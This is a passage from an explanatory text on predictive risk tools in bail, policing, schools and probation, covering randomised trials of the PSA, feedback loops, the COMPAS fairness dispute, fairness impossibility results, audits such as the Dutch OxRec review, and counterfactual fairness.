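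Detention is an unusually favourable case for prediction, because people in jail can hardly miss court or commit crimes outside. If jail lowers one person's risk from 60% to zero and another's from 35% to zero, the effects are 60 and 35 percentage points, so ranking people by risk is the same as ranking them by effect. Liu and colleagues give a similar account of a Los Angeles programme that uses predictions to decide whom to offer cash before they become homeless. If a large payment prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, the programme mainly needs to predict who those people are.

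The researchers still had to deal with selective labels, and could avoid part of the problem by using differences between judges:

1. Take the defendants whom lenient judges released, so that everyone's behaviour is on record.
2. Rank these people by predicted risk, and remove the riskiest until the share in jail matches that of a stricter judge.
3. Compare the crime rate that remains with the stricter judge's crime rate.

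The comparison works if the judges had similar defendants. It shows whether the algorithm would have chosen the additional people to jail better than the strict judge did. It can't fully test the simulated court, which would also release some people the real judges jailed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, then check how much worse than estimated the outcomes would have to be for the gains to disappear.

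The gains also depend on courts following the ranking, but judges can overrule it. Judges may also have aims that the model doesn't account for, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home. The researchers checked some of these aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. But the simulation covers only what happens before trial, so it leaves out the convictions, lost jobs and later crimes that Dobbie, Goldin and Yang measured. This matters less for the option of jailing 41.9% fewer people, since reducing detention would probably reduce those harms too.

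Dobbie and Yang (2019), in *Proposals for Improving the U.S. Pretrial System*, concluded that risk tools should be tested in pilots and used more widely if the pilots succeeded. They thought the evidence already justified two simpler measures nationwide: text-message reminders of court dates and the release of more low-risk defendants. That seems sensible, because the simulation shows that judges' decisions could be better, but not that giving judges a score would improve them.

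### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a test with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. Because the PSA uses no facts about jobs, family or neighbourhood, the trial tested the use of a risk score in court but not the value of social background.

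In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge could always see a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and could ignore the PSA. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed each case for two years.

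*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an interim data set of 1,891 people's first cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The judge set 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. The PSA therefore affected which people had to pay cash bail more than it affected how many did.

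*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report. The table gives the decisions for people who scored 5 for new crime, the second-highest level.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes made no detectable difference to what defendants did. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant differences.

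Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't classify risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail hardly deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented misconduct in only about one case in 20.

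The latest analysis asks whether the PSA helped the judge make fewer mistakes. Two decisions count as mistakes: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the latter directly, but the trial allows a way round this. Let p be the share of defendants who would commit a new crime if given a signature bond. Then

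error rate = (share given cash bail) + 2 × (share given a signature bond who commit a new crime) − p

Since the printouts were assigned at random, p should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. In Imai, Jiang and colleagues' preliminary data, 211 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and committed a new crime, compared with 202 of the 948 in the group with it. The estimated error rate is 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

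In the September 2025 journal version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. They also found that following the PSA automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, as would following Llama 3, a 2024 language model, given the same facts. Showing the judge the PSA only in cases with many risk factors could lower the error rate, but by just one percentage point. The analysis uses only about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method. The final report's finding on outcomes doesn't have that limitation.

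Outcomes didn't improve when Dane County combined the PSA with professional judgment. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a page on the PSA's own website, cites consistent results from studies of the tool's predictions as grounds for confidence that this combination can improve decisions.

The PSA can encourage cash bail in one court and discourage it in another. In Dane County, when the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. In a similar trial in four Utah counties, Imai, Shin and colleagues found the reverse. When Utah judges didn't see the PSA, they imposed cash bail in about 80% of the cases where it would have recommended release without bail. They released about 18% of all defendants without bail when they didn't see the PSA, and about 24% when they did.

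A trial can also underestimate a tool's effect if a judge learns from the printouts and applies those lessons to cases that have no printout. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how several judges' biases would change the estimated effect on decisions. The simulation leaves defendants' outcomes as they were, so it can't show how many crimes different judges would have prevented.

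### When predictions change the data

In bail and policing, acting on a prediction can also change the evidence that people later use to judge it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, more than the police can handle, so each officer makes about one arrest a month. The department starts with 50 officers in each district. In the first month, by chance, they make 52 arrests in the East and 48 in the West. Each month, the department moves ten officers to the district with more arrests.

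| Month | Officers, East and West | Arrests, East and West |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 52 and 48 |
| 2 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 3 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| 4 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |

By the fourth month, the East has four times as many arrests, although crime there is no higher. A model trained on these arrests would predict future arrests well as long as the police followed it. If the department instead divided its officers in proportion to last month's arrests, the split would stay at about 52 to 48. That is less harmful, but it would never correct the original mistake. Dividing arrests by the number of officers would reveal the problem, since both districts have one arrest per officer.

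Feedback can also make a mistaken forecast about a person come true. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending, but a model puts it at 40%. Because of the higher score, a court jails them for several weeks. Some lose their jobs, and after their release 40 reoffend. A reviewer who checks calibration will find the forecast exactly right. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) warn of this danger, citing research suggesting that imprisonment weakens family ties and job prospects, which can lead to more crime and so seem to justify more imprisonment.

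The opposite can happen when the action helps, as intensive care helped the pneumonia patients with asthma. If a school gives extra teaching to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out, and most of them graduate, the model will look inaccurate because the teaching helped. Liu and colleagues also mention "zombie predictions", in which models overestimate risk because they don't account for recent reforms, such as new services for defendants awaiting trial.

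To detect feedback, an institution has to record what it did after each prediction. Ideally, it would also make some decisions without the score. For example, a police department could assign a tenth of its patrols at random and compare districts using only the arrests those patrols make.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts each public school student's risk of not graduating, so that staff can help those at high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues studied nearly a decade of its data. The system accurately ranked students by risk. To estimate whether its warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the thresholds between risk categories.

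They found that the warnings might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that the warnings had no effect. A warning doesn't provide a tutor or pay for a bus, and a teacher may already know which students are struggling.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Dropping out was so closely tied to a student's school and district that directing help to whole schools or districts could work about as well as choosing individual students. A model of social background may predict accurately because disadvantage is concentrated in certain places, in which case a list of those places may be nearly as useful as the model.

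Predictions can be more useful when someone has the means to act on them. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, according to Liu and colleagues. That increase reflects the whole programme, including the advisers, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### Proposals to study interventions instead

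Barabas and colleagues argue that the main ethical question about risk assessment is what it is for, and that the debate about accuracy and bias has obscured this. They write that American assessments in the 1920s were clinical interviews meant to guide treatment. In the 1970s, as faith in rehabilitation collapsed, statistical tools based on fixed facts such as criminal history replaced these interviews. Later tools added things that people can change, such as employment and drug use, even though many of these predicted reoffending less well.

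The later tools aim to guide treatment, but their makers still choose the factors by regression, which can't separate causes from correlates. Barabas and colleagues therefore propose using machine learning only to find factors worth investigating, then testing those factors in a causal model of crime. They extend the argument to bail, where they want tools that help judges choose the conditions of someone's release.

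They are right about any tool that claims to show what treatment a person needs. They go too far if they mean that prediction should have no role, since a court that has decided to detain a few people still needs a way to choose them.

Liu and colleagues make a broader proposal that allows for prediction. They want developers to trace how a prediction will affect a decision, and how that decision will affect people, before anyone trains a model. Developers can then choose between predicting risk, predicting outcomes under each available action, and estimating effects directly. They should also compare the system with what the institution would otherwise do, which may be to apply a simple rule about who qualifies for help. Once the system is in use, researchers should measure changes in decisions and outcomes as well as the predictions' accuracy.

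The most common objection is that trials are slow. In Dane County, the final results came in January 2024, more than six years after the trial began. The county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, without waiting for those results, according to a county official's memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

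Trials can also be expensive, especially when effects are small. A trial needs about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 35% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 60% to 58%, it needs about 9,500 in each group. Finding out which kinds of people benefit most requires even more people. By contrast, a prison service can test a risk score on records it already has. Even good estimates of effects don't help if nobody acts on them. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which training programme was likely to help each jobseeker most.

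Some trials would be unethical, because nobody should toss a coin to decide whether a person goes to jail, or withhold help that is known to work. Other trials avoid these problems. Dane County randomised the information a judge saw, and left the decision to the judge. Where judges already differ, researchers can learn from the differences without changing anyone's treatment. And if 300 people qualify for 100 places on a programme whose benefits are unknown, 200 will miss out however the service chooses. Choosing by lottery would be at least as fair as using an untested score, and would let researchers find out whether the programme works.

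## Comparing errors between groups

A tool can improve decisions on average and still be much harder on one group than on another. Deleting race or religion from the data, usually the first remedy people try, may do little to fix this. COMPAS's questions don't cover race, for example, but ProPublica adjusted for defendants' age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, and found that black defendants in Broward County were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The gap has to come from other inputs that vary with race.

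Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, and a certain postcode is four times as common in the first group as in the second. Someone who lives there has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group (odds of 4 to 1). If they also went to a school that is three times as common in that group, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. A first name that is five times as common raises them to 60 to 1, or 98%. The calculation assumes that the three facts are unrelated within each group, but even when they overlap, a few such facts give a good indication of someone's group.

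A model can also reproduce a difference between groups without identifying anyone's group. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are arrested again, wherever they live. The East of the city is 80% A and the West is 80% B. A model that uses only the district will forecast 46% for the East and 34% for the West. Part of the difference between the groups remains, and members of B who live in the East get a forecast of 46% although their real rate is 30%.

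Deleting the proxies as well would leave little to predict with. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that nearly every commonly used feature correlates at least partly with group membership. It also notes that people can discriminate without using race explicitly, as American officials did until the 1960s when they used literacy tests to stop black people from voting.

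Deleting a trait from a model can harm the people the deletion is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that jailed everyone with a 7 would therefore jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but according to ProPublica, Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016 because it makes the scores more accurate.

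### Five tests

Since deletion settles so little, researchers compare the model's results for each group. They begin by sorting the members of a group into a two-by-two table:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) |
| New arrest | False negatives (FN) | True positives (TP) |

The usual tests of group fairness each require one statistic to be the same in every group.

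| Test | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of everyone whom the model flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of people without a new arrest whom it flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of people with a new arrest whom it misses | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged people who have a new arrest | TP / (TP + FP) |
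| Calibration within groups | Share with a new arrest at each score s | P(new arrest given score s and group) |

The last test doesn't depend on a threshold. At each score, the same share of people in each group should have the predicted outcome. If the scores are probabilities, that share should also match the score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so people who score 7 only need to be rearrested at the same rate in each group.

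Equal selection rates make most sense in hiring or admissions, where an employer or university may want to take people from each group in proportion. American employers and software developers often apply the "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* objects that this isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that such a crude test misses suspect practices and raises false alarms. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds equal selection rates hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Most of the argument about COMPAS has concerned the other tests.

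### ProPublica and Northpointe

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that presented ProPublica's findings, begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is black, was 18 and had a juvenile record of misdemeanours when she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and tried to ride off on them. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when he shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

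Two cases prove little, since any tool with 65% accuracy will get some pairs of cases badly wrong. The main evidence came from the 7,214 people whose two-year records ProPublica considered complete. The journalists treated every score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. They then made a two-by-two table for each race, as a 2006 study of another risk tool had done.

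| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had given white defendants low scores much more often than black defendants. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against black people.

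Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* said the company "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. It based its defence on the last row of the table. Flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged people were arrested again, whether they were black or white. Precision was slightly higher for black defendants. Chouldechova later confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated for both races and that precision was about equal at the disputed thresholds.

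ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers were both correct. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people had a new arrest.

Critics also thought ProPublica's threshold was too low, and that only scores of 8 or more should count as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica tried this, the ratio got worse, with black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. The cutoff error that Barenstein found inflates the base rates and precision in the table, but not the false positive rates.

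### Why a tool can't pass every test

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was no accident. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision (short for "positive predictive value"), and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

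FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 217 | 130 |
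| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

To lower the first group's false positive rate to 19%, a developer would have to accept either more missed reoffenders or a difference in precision between groups. At the same precision, the tool would miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still missed 35%, precision would have to rise to 78%, and flagged people's likelihood of reoffending would then differ between groups.

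The formula also gives an estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the base rates. If black defendants had had the white base rate of 39%, with their own precision and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. That accounts for 17 of the 21 points between the two groups. Giving white defendants the black base rate instead yields an estimate of 15 points.

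Chouldechova's result is about flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
3. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.

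The theorem states that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes only a few lines. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who don't. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × b = p × (1 − a)

If a is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The second and third conditions make a and b the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. Otherwise, a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition as much as to COMPAS.

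Also requiring equal selection rates makes the problem harder. In a group with base rate p, the share of people a tool flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, their shares can be equal only if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which makes it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different route and recommends changing legal frameworks that judge a classifier by its selection rates.

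*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers a way round these results by assuming that people change their behaviour in response to how a tool classifies them. The tool can then have equal error rates and equal precision across groups, but only if members of different groups receive different rewards or penalties for the same classification, which most courts would find worse than the original problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. It leaves room for approximate fairness, since a developer can remove some of the information about group membership and keep some predictive power.

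### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Since a tool can't pass every test, someone has to decide which ones matter. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor measure of fairness because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose a model gives everyone's true risk, which is either 20% or 60%, and a court detains everyone whose risk is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
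|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of 60% | 500 | 250 |
| People with a risk of 20% | 500 | 750 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

The court treats people with the same risk alike, and the model estimates everyone's risk correctly. Yet the error rates differ in the same direction as they did for COMPAS, only because group A has more high-risk members. The philosopher Long (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*.

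Making the rates equal can require a different risk threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent rearrest for defendants in Broward County, where 21% of black and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. They supposed that a court detained everyone with a risk above 25%, which amounts to accepting the jailing of four people to prevent one violent crime. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be a threshold of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Their text has these two numbers the other way round, but only this order fits their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, black neighbourhoods would suffer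 most of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

A developer could also equalise the false positive rates by making the model worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave them all the average score of the merged group. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than guessing, so which of them were jailed depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

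Even the police can change a tool's false positive rate, by changing whom they arrest. Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 black defendants who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. The police then start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in another 1,000 low-risk black defendants, none of whom will reoffend and none of whom the tool flags. The rate falls to 20%, although the new policy has helped nobody.

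Unequal error rates can still do harm, even though these are good reasons not to set thresholds by equalising them. Chouldechova considers a policy under which people with high scores get a stricter penalty. If a high score adds 30 days in jail, then at ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not have had a new arrest, black defendants serve 13.5 extra days on average and white defendants serve 7. This 6.5-day difference is the same whether the base rates are accurate or come from biased policing. A court could reduce it without setting separate thresholds. If a high score added only 10 days, the difference would fall to about two days. And if a high score led to help instead of jail, as it may with a tool that US federal probation officers use to plan supervision, the group with more false positives would get more of the help.

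Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between the two camps. She argues that precision concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. For fairness, she thinks the ratio of false positives to false negatives is more informative. In the Broward County data, there were 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among black defendants, and 76 for every 100 among white defendants. Hellman sees such a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, though not as unfair in itself. That seems about right, because it makes the comparison a reason to investigate without requiring anyone to equalise the numbers.

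Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate tool, even if the model has to use race to decide which other features count. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race this way, but Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than they think.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, also dispute the base rates, because reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If arrests exaggerate the risk of black defendants, a fairness constraint may correct that error, and the measured loss of accuracy would then not be real. They conclude that constraints on a tool like COMPAS could even improve predictions of violent crime. This is possible, and anyone who estimates how much accuracy a constraint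 loses should first check the label. But without reliable data on crime, it is hard to show that a constraint brings predictions closer to the truth, and for robbery and assault the police records discussed earlier suggest that arrests understate that risk. A poor label also weakens ProPublica's case, because some of the 805 black and 349 white "false positives" may have committed crimes without being arrested.

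Northpointe's preferred test, equal precision, also has problems. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) trained a model on the COMPAS data and searched for the best detention rule with equal precision for Caucasians and everyone else. With one set of values for correct decisions and errors, the best rule detained non-Caucasians with a risk above just 5%, which was almost all of them, but Caucasians only above 27%. Non-Caucasians had the higher base rate, and detaining many low-risk people in that group lowered its precision to match that of Caucasians.

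Calibration can conceal deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse black applicants, most of whom live in postcodes where many borrowers default. The bank ignores income and credit history and scores people by postcode alone. If black and white borrowers within each postcode default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated for both races, yet the bank turns away black applicants who would have repaid. A reviewer would detect the discrimination only by checking whether the bank had left out useful information about individuals.

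### What a group audit should report

An auditor helps readers most by publishing the four counts for each group, at the threshold officials use and at a few others, because anyone can then calculate whichever rate they consider important. Northpointe and Chouldechova could test other definitions of fairness on the same people because ProPublica released its data as well as its tables. The auditor should also publish each group's rearrest rate at each score, because two groups can have equal precision above a threshold even if the same score corresponds to different rearrest rates.

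Each rate also needs a margin of error. ProPublica's false positive rates have margins of about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of 21 points. Margins are wider for smaller groups, where chance can often explain a gap that large. If a group has 40 people who don't reoffend and a tool flags 12 of them, the false positive rate is 30%, give or take 14 points. A finding of "no significant difference" for such a group is weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

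Comparing errors between races and then between sexes can miss a problem that affects, for example, only black men. Suppose each of the four groups below contains 100 people who don't reoffend.

| People flagged | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 20 | 30% |
| White | 20 | 40 | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A model can have equal false positive rates by race and by sex, yet have twice the rate for black men and white women as for black women and white men. But auditors can't keep dividing people into smaller groups indefinitely. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands already make 30 groups. Many of these will be tiny, and at the usual 5% level, one or two of 30 comparisons would look significant by chance. It helps to choose the most important combinations before looking at the results.

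Audits should also continue after the tool is in use. US law requires an annual review of PATTERN, which the federal prison service uses to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers five racial and ethnic groups and reports that PATTERN's general scores overpredict reoffending by black, Hispanic and Asian people, relative to white people. In an earlier round of the institute's results, some of the scores for violence had the opposite error, underpredicting reoffending by black people and Native American men. No single correction for race would fix both errors, and an auditor who tested only one kind of score would have missed one of them.

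Even a careful comparison of errors assumes that the label is the right thing to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an American health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who compared only the errors in predicting costs could have passed the algorithm. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the objective, who benefits from it and who can contest the results. Error rates for whole groups also don't show whether an equally accurate model would have treated a particular person differently, a problem that Castillo (2026) raises about prisoners' scores.

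### The Dutch audit of OxRec

In 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published an audit of OxRec, a tool the probation service used about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. OxRec calculates the risk of reoffending from factors including age, gender, substance use, income and neighbourhood, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

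The inspectorate's most serious finding was a software error, unrelated to the choice between definitions of fairness. Privacy Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, which reproduces the inspectorate's press release, reports that someone had swapped formulas in the software, so the tool had never predicted risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations had assessed the risk incorrectly, which at 44,000 uses a year is about 11,000 people annually. Testing the software against the published formula with a few invented offenders should have caught the mistake before anyone used the tool.

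OxRec often underestimated the risk of reoffending, especially for drug users and people with serious mental health conditions. People in these groups were more likely to reoffend than others with the same low score. This is a failure of calibration that an auditor who compared only ethnic groups could have missed. The probation service paused OxRec on February 12, 2026.

The inspectorate also warned that some of the tool's variables could lead to discrimination. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that researchers had already told the justice ministry in 2020 that using postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. An official said the ministry had taken the warning very seriously, but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant.

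Members of parliament then asked whether it was responsible to drop proven risk factors for fear of discrimination, and whether doing so would make the predictions less accurate. The government confirmed in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official record, that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending. That doesn't show whether dropping them would reduce accuracy, because age and drug use may already provide most of the same information. The probation service could test this by fitting OxRec with and without the disputed variables, then comparing overall accuracy and each group's error rates on people it wasn't trained on.

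## Testing whether group membership unfairly influences the prediction

Refitting OxRec without neighbourhood would show how the error rates change, but not whether neighbourhood was an unfair influence. The tests of group fairness use only each person's group, score and outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that two scores can match on all three, and so get the same result on every such test, even if one penalises people for their group and the other doesn't.

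Their examples include lending, so imagine two banks. Applicants to the profiling bank fit this diagram:

home language ← group → repaying debts → financial record

Group correlates with repayment for reasons the bank doesn't know. The financial record reflects whether someone repays debts, whatever their group. The bank's score adds points for the record to points for the group (or for home language, which reveals the group). Applicants to the income bank fit a different diagram:

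group → income → repaying debts

Here group affects repayment only through income, and the bank scores people by income alone.

Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the two banks' data identical. In both, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. They code the groups as 1 and −1, set the profiling bank's score to record + group, and arrange that at both banks

chance of repaying = 1/(1 + e^(−2 × score))

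Suppose two applicants to the profiling bank have the same record, 0.5. The one in the group coded 1 scores 1.5 and has a 95% chance of repaying, while the other scores −0.5 and has a 27% chance. At the income bank, applicants with incomes of 1.5 and −0.5 (in suitable units) also score 1.5 and −0.5 and have a 95% and 27% chance of repaying, respectively. Both banks' scores are calibrated within each group, and both have unequal error rates between groups.

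To equalise the error rates, the profiling bank would have to stop using group membership and rely on the record. The income bank, which never used group membership, would have to start using it, subtracting 1 from the richer group's scores and adding 1 to the poorer group's.

The features don't settle the matter either, because the same data set of language, record and income can fit both diagrams. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a test like theirs can't prove a model fair or unfair. Telling the banks apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

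### Changing the group and recomputing the score

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, build a test on that causal knowledge. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be the group, X the other features and Ŷ(a) the prediction the person would get as a member of group a. The requirement is

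P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Both sides concern the same person, whose real group is a and whose real features are x.

It isn't enough to change the entry for group in the person's file, because belonging to another group might also have changed their schooling, address or arrest record. Suppose the police patrol one group more heavily, and the number of prior arrests on record is

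priors = 2 + A + U

where A is 1 for the heavily policed group and 0 for everyone else, and U stands for everything else that affects arrests, such as how often someone offends. A man in the heavily policed group has 5 priors. The test has three steps:

1. Infer his unobserved traits. Since 5 = 2 + 1 + U, his U is 2.
2. Change his group. Set A to 0 and leave U at 2.
3. Recompute his record. He would have had 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 priors.

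A score that counts priors would fall from 5 to 4, so it isn't counterfactually fair, while a score built on U would stay at 2.

To calculate U, a modeller has to know the group. A man outside the heavily policed group who also has 5 priors has a U of 3, but a model that doesn't use group as an input gives both men the same score. Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the regression cancels the error exactly.

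Adding group membership as a predictor doesn't always make a model fair. In another of their examples, segregation affects where people live, and people in heavily patrolled areas have more arrests. A regression that predicts arrests from both race and neighbourhood still isn't counterfactually fair, because race affects the label. The simplest remedy is to use only features that group membership doesn't affect, but a model that predicts from social background may have few of those. The alternative is to estimate something like U.

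Kusner and colleagues tried this on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. A model that also used race and sex had a root mean squared error of 0.873. Leaving them out raised the error to 0.894, but the predictions still changed when the researchers altered a student's race in their causal model. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% higher than the first model's. The increase is modest, but the fairness of these two models depends on the causal model being right.

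### Deciding which influences are unfair

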